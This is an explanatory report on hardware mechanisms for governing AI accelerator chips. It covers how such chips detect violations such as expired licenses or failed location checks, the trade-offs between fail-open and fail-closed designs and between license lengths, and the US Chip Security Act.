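# How a governed AI chip should respond when it detects a violation

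## Governed AI chips and the checks they can fail

An AI accelerator is a processor that specializes in multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training and running AI models. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors, and engineers still call them GPUs. The standard example in research on this subject is the H100, a 2022 model from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. It has about 80 billion transistors. A single H100 can run a modest model, but training a frontier model takes a cluster of thousands of accelerators, in the largest cases more than 100,000, linked fast enough to work as one machine. A training run is the whole computation, in which the cluster feeds large amounts of data through a model to make it better at some task.

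Governments that want some control over advanced AI have focused on these chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make and that have to be shipped, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied. The United States restricts exports of the best chips to China, but smuggling is widespread. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s was smuggled to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Exporters have little control over a chip once it has left the warehouse, which has led to proposals for governed chips, meaning accelerators with built-in functions that check or enforce rules about who uses them, where, or for what.

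### What the hardware adds

Such a function is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for anything embedded in AI hardware that serves a policy goal, such as transparency or limiting who can obtain chips. Some of these mechanisms need new circuits, while others need only an update to the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Most designs use the same four parts.

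Ordinary computers already use signed firmware. The manufacturer attaches a digital signature to each firmware version, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip stores the public key, checks the signature each time it powers on, and does not start if the check fails.

A chip with a unique device key holds the private key, while outsiders hold the matching public key. A message with the chip's signature must have come from that chip, as long as nobody has copied the private key out of it.

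A usage meter tracks how much work the chip has done, which it could measure in operations, clock cycles, energy, or bytes moved to memory. James Petrie, a Future of Life Institute researcher who has designed a licensing circuit in detail, favors clock cycles because they are easy to track and comparatively hard to falsify. A meter is most useful with an operating license, a signed message that permits one specific chip a set amount of use. The chip counts down the remaining amount, called its usage allowance.

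Attestation uses the other parts to let a verifier check facts about the chip without relying on the owner's word. The chip measures something about itself, such as which firmware it has loaded or what its meter reads, signs the result with its device key, and sends it to the verifier, who checks the signature.

Much of the technology for governed AI chips already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the H100's features, which include keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, a signature check on its firmware, attestation, and counters for operations, memory traffic and power. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites similar mechanisms already in use, such as the iPhone's block on unauthorized apps and Google's remote checks that the chips in its data centers are sound.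 It proposes a dedicated security module on every high-end AI chip that would check for current firmware and, where a rule calls for one, a current license, and would block the chip from operating if either check failed.

Commercial security features protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but a governed chip may have to resist its own owner, who has physical access, tools and time. For example, Nvidia designed the H100's counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them, so Ansari rates a scheme that reuses them as the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

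### Four triggers

A trigger is an event that calls for a response. The triggers in existing proposals fall into four kinds: a missing authorization, a failed location check, an integrity failure, and a forbidden workload or cluster. It matters how much a trigger establishes, because some are evidence that something forbidden has happened, while others mean only that proof of the owner's compliance is missing. A violation could cause that, but so could a broken cable.

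The simplest case is missing or expired authorization. In the licensing schemes that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a license unlocks a fixed quantity of computation. When the chip has used it up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until a new license arrives. Bill Foster, a US representative and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 of plans for a bill that would stop chips from booting without proper licensing under export controls. The chip can detect only that it has no valid license, not whether the regulator has cut off a smuggler or a clerk at an honest company forgot to renew.

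Location checks are better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at showing that it isn't. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random challenge over the internet and times how long the chip takes to return it signed. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. So if a landmark in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply after 2 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 600 kilometers, and the chip is within 300 kilometers of Singapore. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip may be anywhere within 9,000 kilometers, an area that includes Beijing. Congestion, an indirect cable route or an owner deliberately slowing the reply could also cause that delay, so a slow reply proves very little. The check gives positive evidence of a violation only when fast replies to landmarks elsewhere place the chip in an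 area wholly outside the permitted one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator facing an inconclusive result could "assume the worst", which is a policy choice about how to treat missing proof and adds no evidence of a violation.

An integrity failure means that the chip is no longer in the state its maker left it in. For example, its firmware may not match the signature, or a sensor may register that someone has opened the casing. This is positive evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show who changed it or why, which a regulator would also want to know. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts checks by whether they establish where a chip is, who has it, or what it is doing. An integrity check establishes none of these, but the other checks are unreliable without it, since a meter that runs on altered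 firmware can show any number its owner likes. CNAS distinguishes tamper-proof hardware, which resists interference, from tamper-evident hardware, which only retains lasting marks of it. Tamper-evident hardware may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, in which case a person detects the tampering by looking at the casing, rather than the chip detecting it.

The last kind is a forbidden workload or cluster configuration. Suppose a seller ships accelerators in a sealed pod, a group whose members may exchange data at high speed only with each other. If a chip in the pod detects an extra accelerator on its links, that is positive evidence of a forbidden configuration. But chips in large clusters often fail, and a replacement would set off the same alarm. Evidence about workloads is only probabilistic. Ansari cites classifiers that use signs such as power draw and network traffic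 to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model types. One verdict in twenty is therefore wrong even when the owner is cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their jobs.

An offender has some control over which kind of evidence turns up. A quick reply to a nearby landmark server might reveal that a chip has been diverted to a place or user not allowed to have it, but the chip's holder can prevent that reply by disconnecting it from the internet. Responding only to positive evidence of a violation therefore tends to catch careless offenders.

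### Detecting, deciding and acting

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) argue that detecting a violation and enforcing a response are naturally separate tasks. Their circuits for slowing a chip would work with any detector, on the chip or off it, provided that commands from outside carry cryptographic proof of their origin. A third task, deciding what to do about a violation, comes between these two, and the chip, its maker, its owner or a regulator could do any of the three.

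The chip's own meter, signature check or sensors can detect a violation, and so can a landmark server, which the maker, a regulator or a contractor might run. The owner's cluster-management software is often best placed to detect one, but the owner controls it. The software covers the whole layout, while a single chip or network switch has information only about its immediate neighbors.

The decision can follow a rule written into the firmware years earlier, or an official can make it after reading a file. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that a single body record where each chip should be and verify that it is there, even as the chip changes hands. That body could be the US export-control agency, the chip designers or trusted third parties, and a certified third party should operate the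 servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Petrie and colleagues go further for the most serious decisions and propose licenses that require approval from a majority of a chosen set of governments.

People can also respond to a violation without electronic means. A regulator can send an inspector or open a prosecution, a maker can withhold the next license, and an owner can take a machine out of service. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats investigation as the immediate use of location data, and remote lockdown or throttling as a future use once chips support it.

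What happens after a failed check depends on whether the response is fixed in advance or left to a person. When an allowance runs out, the chip detects this and responds within moments, because people chose the response when they wrote the rule. The case for human review is stronger when the evidence is weaker, as with a location check. Under the CSET scheme, a failed location check is only a lead for an inspector, who may conclude that a router problem caused it.

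### Five responses and three questions

Response modes, the things a chip can do after a trigger, run from mild to severe. The mildest is to report the failure to someone outside while the chip keeps running as before. Throttling slows the chip down. A limit on connections lets it compute at its normal rate but keeps it out of large clusters. A lockout stops it entirely until a valid authorization arrives. Zeroization erases the secret keys inside it, and some designs also blow internal fuses so that the chip never works again.

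Three questions distinguish these responses more usefully than severity alone. The first is whether the response can be reversed, and by whom. A signed message can lift a lockout, but a chip with a blown fuse has to be replaced. The second is whether the response needs outside contact. An owner who controls the network cable can block a report, but a chip can erase its keys without any connection. The third is whether the response harms bystanders, people who share the hardware or depend on it and have broken no rule. Ma and Forzani object to full-chip shutdown partly because it also stops harmless work that has nothing to do with AI. A response that does well on one question often does badly on another. Key erasure needs no contact, which is much of its appeal against smugglers, but it is also the hardest response for an innocent owner to undo.

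### What exists in late 2026

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, published a taxonomy of 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each has a readiness rating on a four-point scale, and some have two ratings because their easy and hard versions differ. The ratings below are relevant to a failed check.

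| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Facility power monitoring, physical inspection | Cloud providers suspending accounts; export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, no basic research | Location checks in software; attestation with existing commercial features | Limits on cluster size through outside equipment |
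| Requires R&D | Plausible, no working prototype | On-chip usage meters; attestation that resists a determined state | Off-switches, remote disablement, licensing enforced in hardware |
| Speculative | Concept without a clear path | Approval of training runs by several parties jointly | Connection limits built into the chip |

None of the actions in the top row's last column happen on a chip. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would most need are also the least mature, including enforcement in hardware, on-chip metering, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and a chip company may be further along in private. Intel already sells licenses that unlock features on its processors, but smugglers would test such a mechanism much harder than paying customers do. Neither of the two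 most detailed designs for governed AI chips had reached fabrication when Ansari wrote.

Ansari cites 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then four more years before enough chips in the field have them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September companion paper on running models after training, uses the same scale and gives rough times of two to three years for "near-term" and five to ten for "requires R&D". Ma and Forzani's throttling circuits, published in July, go further than the policy papers, but they have run only in a simulator.

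On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and the Commerce Department uses its identity and location records in audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* adds that the tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays. Detection is partly automatic, and auditors make the decisions. Because the tool depends on customers installing it, a chip that has already been smuggled out of the system will appear only as a missing record, if at all.

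## Fail-open and fail-closed design

Licenses, location checks and attestations all depend on messages between the chip and an outside party, and those messages sometimes don't get through. Designers have to decide in advance whether a chip that cannot complete a check will keep working (fail-open) or restrict itself (fail-closed).

"Fail-open" and "fail-closed" describe only how a chip responds when a check returns no answer. If a fast reply places a chip in a forbidden country, the check has worked and found a violation, and even a fail-open chip could respond by erasing its keys. Designers can also set the default separately for each check, so that one chip keeps running after a missed location ping but stops when its license runs out.

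Whether a chip fails open or closed is separate from how severe its response is. A chip that shuts down when its license expires fails closed, and so does one that continues at reduced capacity. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest an even gentler fallback. Their proposed device, which nobody has built, seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces the rules. When a license lapses, the device reverts to a "baseline ruleset", a list of computations that the owner may always run. The list could include any work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, and programs that authorities have signed as safe, such as a popular model running with its safeguards. An owner who only runs such models might never need a license. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole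 in it would be very hard to close.

### The argument for failing closed

Whoever holds a chip can cut its connection, and a fail-open chip keeps running when it receives nothing. A fail-open design therefore restrains only offenders who are careless enough to leave the chip connected.

It is hard to dispute that a chip's holder controls its connection. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most work to get around this. It describes a location check that uses a 5G radio inside the chip's own package, so that the messages never pass through the owner's software or network equipment. The paper still assumes that an adversary can drop any transmission, and a metal enclosure blocks radio signals. An offender also loses little by cutting the link unless the design imposes a penalty for it.

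A chip's grace period is the time it runs normally after its last successful check. A strictly fail-open chip has a grace period that never ends, so it keeps running however many checks it misses. A chip that tolerates missed checks for a month and then slows down is fail-closed with a long grace period. Designers choosing between fail-open and fail-closed are therefore choosing how long the grace period lasts.

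The conclusion is the weakest part, because a regulator can notice that a chip has stopped checking in and act while the chip keeps running. Suppose 5,000 chips in a Malaysian data center are due to check in every week and 400 stop. The regulator can call the owner, send an inspector or block the next shipment, and if the cause was a broken router, the owner has lost no computing time. This would be a large improvement on current enforcement, in which investigators work backward from shipping and payment records. In one Los Angeles case that Rajaraman and colleagues cite, prosecutors brought charges in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. A weekly check-in could reveal a gap within days.

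A chip may fail to respond for reasons other than a violation, though. IAPS points out that chips cannot answer a location check while they are in transit or in a warehouse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists offline and air-gapped sites, which owners deliberately keep off outside networks, among the practical problems that hardware governance has yet to deal with. A chip may also be broken. A regulator would need a record of which chips should be switched on and connected, and the staff to follow up when one isn't.

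A bigger problem is that the regulator may be unable to find or penalize whoever has the chip. When a chip goes silent, the regulator knows only its last registered owner, which may be a shell company that has since dissolved. An established cloud company will answer the regulator's call because it has customers and future orders to lose, but a smuggler's client won't, and the chip can keep running for the rest of its working life. Petrie and colleagues similarly argue that built-in rules are sometimes preferable to punishment because terrorist groups may be indifferent to punishment and powerful states can resist it. So monitoring for silent chips is a reasonable substitute for failing closed when the regulator can find and penalize the owner, but a poor one for diverted chips, which are the main reason for having the mechanism.

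The deployed systems fail open. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that location checks over the internet and Nvidia's fleet software produce only a report. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification on exported chips. IAPS reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

### The dead man's switch

A remote stop command has the same weakness as a fail-open check, because the holder of a diverted chip can block it. A dead man's switch instead stops the chip unless fresh permission keeps arriving, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a handle. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose this approach because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The regulator can stop such a chip without finding it by no longer issuing licenses,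 and a holder who cuts the connection also blocks new licenses. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

In Petrie's design, which exists only on paper, the usage allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so the chip cannot work until it receives a valid license. Because the meter counts work, a chip in storage uses none of its allowance, and its owner loses nothing if it is out of contact until someone switches it on. The zero start is less convenient after a power cut, when every chip in a data center needs a new license at once, possibly while the network is down. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that makes recovery easier. A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license, but it can keep unused licenses in memory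 and load the next one by itself.

A dead man's switch needs regular permission, but not a live connection. Under the 2024 design, the owner of an air-gapped site could collect its chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator from another machine, and carry the licenses in by hand. The 2025 design is harder to use this way because each chip must first produce about 10 kilobytes of requests for the owner to send out. Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centers may worry that other data could leave with the requests.

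The harm to an innocent owner depends heavily on what happens after a single missed message. 5G CATS has the best data on this. Its verifier sets a time limit that about one honest reply in 1,000 will miss. An earlier scheme erased a key after one failure. Over 1,000 rounds, that rule would erase an honest chip's key with a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied a permanent lock to recorded timings from 20 simulated honest chips, it disabled 11 of them.

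Their replacement is an execution lease, a very short license that the verifier issues after each passed round. A chip that misses a round pauses until it passes one, and if the challenges stop arriving, the lease runs out and the chip halts. In the same replay, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. The verifier also counts misses and flags any chip with nine or more in 1,000 rounds. It flagged none of the honest chips, but it flagged all 20 chips when the signal secretly traveled an extra 100 kilometers of fiber. These figures come from replayed timings on an uncongested simulated network, and Rajaraman and colleagues have not implemented the lease. Still, the results show that a design can fail closed on every missed message without much harm, provided the response is mild and reverses itself.

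### Choosing the grace period

A license that lasts one round stops a stolen chip almost immediately, but it also stops a legitimately used chip whenever the link fails. A longer license delays both shutdowns.

Let L be the length of a license and r its age when the chip renews it, and assume the new license replaces the old one. If the connection fails just before a renewal, the chip has L − r left, which is the longest outage an honest owner can be sure of surviving. Someone who steals the chip just after a renewal can run it for the full L. If the theft happens at a random moment, the thief can run it for L − r/2 on average.

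With a 14-day license that renews at day 7, an honest owner's chip can always survive a 7-day outage, and a stolen chip runs for between 7 and 14 days, or 10.5 on average. Lengthening the license without changing the renewal day doesn't improve this trade-off, because each added day gives both the honest owner and the thief one more day. Earlier renewal helps. For example, an 8-day license that renews daily also survives a 7-day outage but limits a stolen chip to at most 8 days, though the regulator must issue seven times as many licenses.

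| License length, L | Age at renewal, r | Outage an honest chip always survives | Longest run after theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |
| 8 days | 1 day | 7 days | 8 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| 14 days, plus two saved licenses | 7 days | 35 days | 42 days |

The last row shows the effect of saving up unused licenses. Each spare license adds L to both columns if the thief gets the spares along with the chip. An owner who secretly diverts its own chips always has the spares.

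The sample license in Petrie's 2024 paper permits 10^15 clock cycles, which last about 6.8 days at 1.7 gigahertz. The chip loads a new license only when the old one has run out, so a chip with no spare would stop if an outage began at that moment. Petrie therefore suggests storing several. If the owner keeps one spare and replaces it as soon as the chip loads it, the chip can always keep running through an outage of 6.8 days, and a diverted chip can run for up to 13.6 days, almost the same as in the 14-day example. At a lower clock speed, the licenses would last longer but permit the same number of cycles.

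A company could deliberately stockpile licenses. If it gets a one-week license for each chip every week but uses its chips only half the time, after a year it has 26 unused licenses per chip, enough for six months of continuous work after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie considers this situation, in which regulators halt approvals because of some new danger. The 2024 paper proposes attestation, in which the regulator asks for a signed report that the chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. In the 2025 design, each license is tied to a random number that the chip has just generated, which prevents anyone from using a license twice. But new licenses still add to the chip's allowance, so the regulator would have to replace only what the chip has used. Otherwise, a chip that renewed a 14-day license at day 7 would have 21 days left.

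Hardware limits the choice as well. A chip can record which licenses it has used by burning a tiny fuse for each, but Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each license uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits needs licenses that average at least 18 days to last five years. New chips could have more bits, and Petrie calculates that about 2,000 would be enough for daily licenses over the same period.

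The grace period also has to be long enough for people to repair the connection or find another. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. The better those backups are, the shorter a license can be. An outage at the licensing authority is worse than a broken cable because it affects every owner at once.

### Revoked certificates in web browsers

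Browser makers had argued about the same default for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to a public key. If someone steals the matching private key, the owner can ask the issuing authority to revoke the certificate, or declare it invalid before it expires. A browser can check for revocation by querying the authority when it visits the site. If no answer comes, a "hard-fail" browser rejects the certificate and a "soft-fail" browser accepts it.

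Nearly all browsers failed soft. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explained why in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), on his personal blog, ImperialViolet. Revocation checks often fail for innocent reasons. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, may block them until the guest logs in on a page that itself needs a certificate. And if every browser failed hard, an attacker could make large parts of the web unreachable by disabling a few of the servers that answer these checks.

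Langley also thought that soft-fail checks were useless. An attacker must already be able to intercept the victim's traffic to exploit a stolen certificate, and can therefore usually block the query too. An earlier ImperialViolet post, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compared soft-fail to a seat belt that "snaps when you crash". The same argument supports fail-closed chips, and it is stronger for them because a chip's holder can control the connection without breaking into a network.

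GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* recommended Firefox's hard-fail option and reported that the company, Gibson Research, had used it since its introduction without "a single problem". That is good evidence that a careful user can live with hard-fail, but it doesn't show what would happen if every browser used it. Website owners could also choose hard-fail through a certificate marker called Must-Staple, which obliged a site to supply recent proof that its certificate was valid. According to Helme's *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, Must-Staple was unpopular because it made a site's availability depend on a server that its owner didn't control. Owners of licensed chips would have the same complaint.

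Langley made one exception, for signed programs. Someone who emails a malicious program with a stolen signature doesn't need to control the victim's network, so even a soft-fail query makes the attack harder. The nearest equivalent among chips is a stolen accelerator sold to a buyer who doesn't know about the theft and connects it as usual, which a fail-open check would catch.

Chrome's solution was to send every browser a regularly updated list of the most important revocations. An attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation to defeat it, which is much harder than blocking one query. Chrome's approach would not work for diverted chips, because a holder can block updates to a chip for years.

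The web's certificate authorities have since moved toward expiry, as ImperialViolet had suggested in 2014. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, was handling about 340 billion queries a month in early 2025 and switched off its query service that August. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, since each query reveals to the authority which site someone is visiting. ISRG's *Replacing OCSP with CRLs*, from the organization behind Let's Encrypt, had noted beforehand that most of the software making these queries would "fail open", so the check was easy to retire because most software had never depended on the answer.

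In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that revocation is unreliable, so a stolen certificate with the usual 90-day lifetime could stay useful until it expires. The short certificates are optional, but Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives an industry-wide limit of 47 days on certificate lifetimes from March 2029.

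A 160-hour certificate is a dead man's switch that lasts almost as long as Petrie's sample license, which runs for 163 hours at 1.7 gigahertz. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says that Certbot, its widely used renewal program, renews certificates of less than 10 days when half their life remains. A site with a 160-hour certificate can therefore survive an 80-hour renewal outage, and a thief can use a stolen certificate for at most 160 hours.

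Expiry works well on the web partly because browser users want protection from bad certificates. The holder of a diverted chip wants to get around expiry and has physical access to the chip. A short license makes it useless to block messages to the chip, but the mechanism that enforces expiry must still resist tampering.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons designers have had to build locks on that assumption, for weapons that might fall into the wrong hands. Under what insiders call the "always/never rule", a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never otherwise, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The two requirements conflict when communications fail. A weapon that is sure to work after an attack on Washington must be able to work without a message from Washington,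 which also makes it easier to use without permission.

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. It fails closed, so a stolen weapon stays locked, and so does a weapon whose rightful crew has lost contact with its commanders. For decades the US Navy did not put these locks on its submarines' missiles, partly because communication with a submerged submarine is unreliable. Submarine crews now need an authorization code from outside the submarine before they can launch, according to the Department of Defense.

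Presidents also dealt with lost communications by giving permission in advance. According to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, up to seven senior commanders between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations had authority to launch nuclear weapons under conditions the president had set beforehand. A commander could not use this authority on a weapon with a code lock unless he also had the code. Feaver and Geers conclude that the policy favors "always" at the expense of "never", and that the risk is tolerable only if the commanders have complete integrity.

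A stock of saved licenses involves the same tradeoff. A regulator that gives a company ten weekly licenses at once lets it keep working through an outage, but has to trust it for those ten weeks.

The comparison has limits because the consequences of wrongly blocking or allowing use differ so much between warheads and chips. A warhead spends nearly its whole life unused, so keeping it locked rarely gets in the way, whereas an accelerator is useful only when it is running. A single wrongful detonation would be a catastrophe, and the Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature one in normal conditions to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. A few stolen chips that run for another week do much less harm. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and at that scale a grace period of several days is a reasonable way to keep honest data centers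 running through an outage.

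## Reporting the failure and leaving the chip running

The least a chip can do after a failed check is report it. In this alert-only response, it sends a message to someone outside and keeps running at full speed, with its links and keys intact, while people decide what to do next. The location checks now in use on AI chips stop at reporting, as would the Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming US law in early December 2026.

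### What an alert contains

The person who receives an alert can't see the machine, so the message has to identify the chip, name the check that failed and give the time. The chip signs all of this with its device key, which prevents an owner from passing off one chip's report as another's. An owner may be able to reset the chip's clock, so the receiver can send a new random number with each request and have the chip include it in the signed reply. A reply with the right number must be newer than the request. A chip with altered firmware could still sign false information, such as a false location, so a good report also attests to the firmware.

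If a chip transmits only when something goes wrong, its owner can hide every violation by unplugging a cable. It is better for the chip to send a signed all-clear on a fixed schedule, so that a missing message is itself an alert. The owner can still block an all-clear but can't forge one without the chip's key.

Numbering the reports helps show whether a chip was running while it was silent. Suppose a chip produces one report per day of operation, numbers them in order, and keeps the count in memory that survives a power cut. If the last report before a three-month silence was number 200 and the next is number 201, the chip was probably switched off in a warehouse. If the next is number 290, the chip was running the whole time, and its owner should explain why the reports didn't arrive. This only works if the chip eventually reconnects, which someone who bought a smuggled chip has no reason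 to allow.

### Seals and inspections

A tamper-evident seal is a passive alert that an inspector checks on a later visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long used metal seals. An inspector records the unique markings inside a metal cap, runs a wire through a container's lid and locks the ends into the cap. Anyone who opens the container has to break the wire or the cap, and a replacement cap would have different markings.

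A seal on a server's casing would work the same way. It needs no electricity, network connection or trustworthy firmware, so it suits air-gapped sites. But it doesn't record when someone opened the casing.

Inspectors don't have to examine every machine. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 chips in a data center are missing and an inspector picks 50 entries from the inventory at random. The chance that at least one of those chips is missing is about 98%. If only 50 chips are missing, it is about 40%, so sampling is much better at catching large-scale diversion than small thefts. The inspector can also have each chip sign a random number on the spot, which stops the owner from filling the racks with machines borrowed from elsewhere.

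Advance notice weakens inspections. The Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner could move incriminating equipment off-site before the auditors arrive. A seal is less vulnerable to advance notice, because a week's warning doesn't help an owner repair a broken one.

Surprise visits can take longer to detect diversion than scheduled ones. If an inspector comes on the same date every year, a diversion at a random moment goes unnoticed for six months on average. If visits are entirely unpredictable and average one a year, the expected wait is a full year. But an owner who doesn't know when the inspector will return can't safely use the chips elsewhere for eleven months and then bring them back.

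### From an alert to a penalty

An alert doesn't affect the chip itself, so its effect depends on how people respond and how quickly. The table gives an illustrative timeline for chips that report weekly, in which the regulator allows two weeks for repairs, then gives the owner ten days to answer a query, and needs another 30 days to get an inspector to the site.

| Step | Days after the chips disappear | Effect on an established owner | Effect on the holder of smuggled chips |
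|---|---|---|---|
| Missed report | Up to 7 | None yet | None |
| Query to the registered owner | 21 | Has to explain | None |
| Deadline for an answer | 31 | New orders on hold | May lose a supplier |
| Inspection | 61 | Fines and lost sales if chips are missing | None if the chips have moved |
| Prosecution | Often years | Criminal penalties | None outside the law's reach |

If a chip lasts five years, 61 days is about 3% of its working life. A regulator that can reach the owner loses little by taking two months, unless the owner needed the chips only for a single forbidden training run, which might be over by then. If the regulator can't reach the holder, a faster inspection won't help.

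Alerts are more useful for stopping the next shipment. Suppose a smuggling ring gets 400 chips a month through one reseller. If alerts lead the maker to cut off the reseller after two months, the ring has 800 chips. In the Los Angeles smuggling case, 34 months passed between the first alleged exports and the charges. In that time, the hypothetical ring would get 13,600 chips. The ring can set up another shell company, but it needs a new one each time, and sellers can learn to check new customers more carefully.

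The ring's 800 chips would still be worth their full price, because a buyer whose government won't cooperate with American investigators has no reason to pay less for a chip that only sends reports. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, or $29 million to $40 million for the ring's 800.

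### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' record of the bill, *Chip Security Act*. Its sponsors hoped to help exporters as well as investigators. The findings in the original Senate bill suggest that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

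The bill's central term is "chip security mechanism", which the March text defines broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. As Rehman reads it, the Commerce Department chooses among about four options, and any one is enough. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved destination. Another is a certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it has kept secure control of the chips. People make these certifications, unlike the signed reports that chips produce in attestation. The strictest option is ping-based location verification, in which a chip signals its location when it comes online.

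A "chip security mechanism" may therefore involve no function on the chip. The Action Fund defends this flexibility because trade associations had complained that air-gapped data centers could not comply. The wording of the main requirement has also loosened. An August 2025 draft, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The March 2026 text calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The newer wording leaves more room for methods that never measure a chip's location.

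The March text is stricter about chips that don't respond. It would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, whenever the mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted. A missing response would therefore be enough to require a report, although the rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The Action Fund describes an earlier version, under which companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. An offender who unplugs a chip leaves hardly any such evidence. That version also relied on the judgment of companies that White House adviser David Sacks, whom the fund quotes, said "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

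The March text allows the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip but doesn't require it to. Without that record, officials would have no complete list of their own to compare with the reports.

The deadlines in the bill have become longer since May 2025, as Rehman points out:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
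| A rule on reporting failures | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms on chips | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them, within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 on these terms, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by December 2027, and any stronger one might not be required until December 2030. Commerce could move sooner. Rehman has no legal training and calls the critique "not deeply researched", but quotes the bill directly for most of these deadlines. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would do little about chips that smugglers already have.

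The bill would not require chips to stop working. According to the Action Fund, the text may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would restrict a chip to a permitted area. The language the fund quotes only prevents Commerce from using the Act to require a kill switch, although the fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. A manufacturer could still build one, and another law could require one. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, plans to introduce such a law, a licensing requirement for advanced GPUs, in 2027.

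The Chip Security Act is now part of negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the bill. Chow (2026) reported China's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

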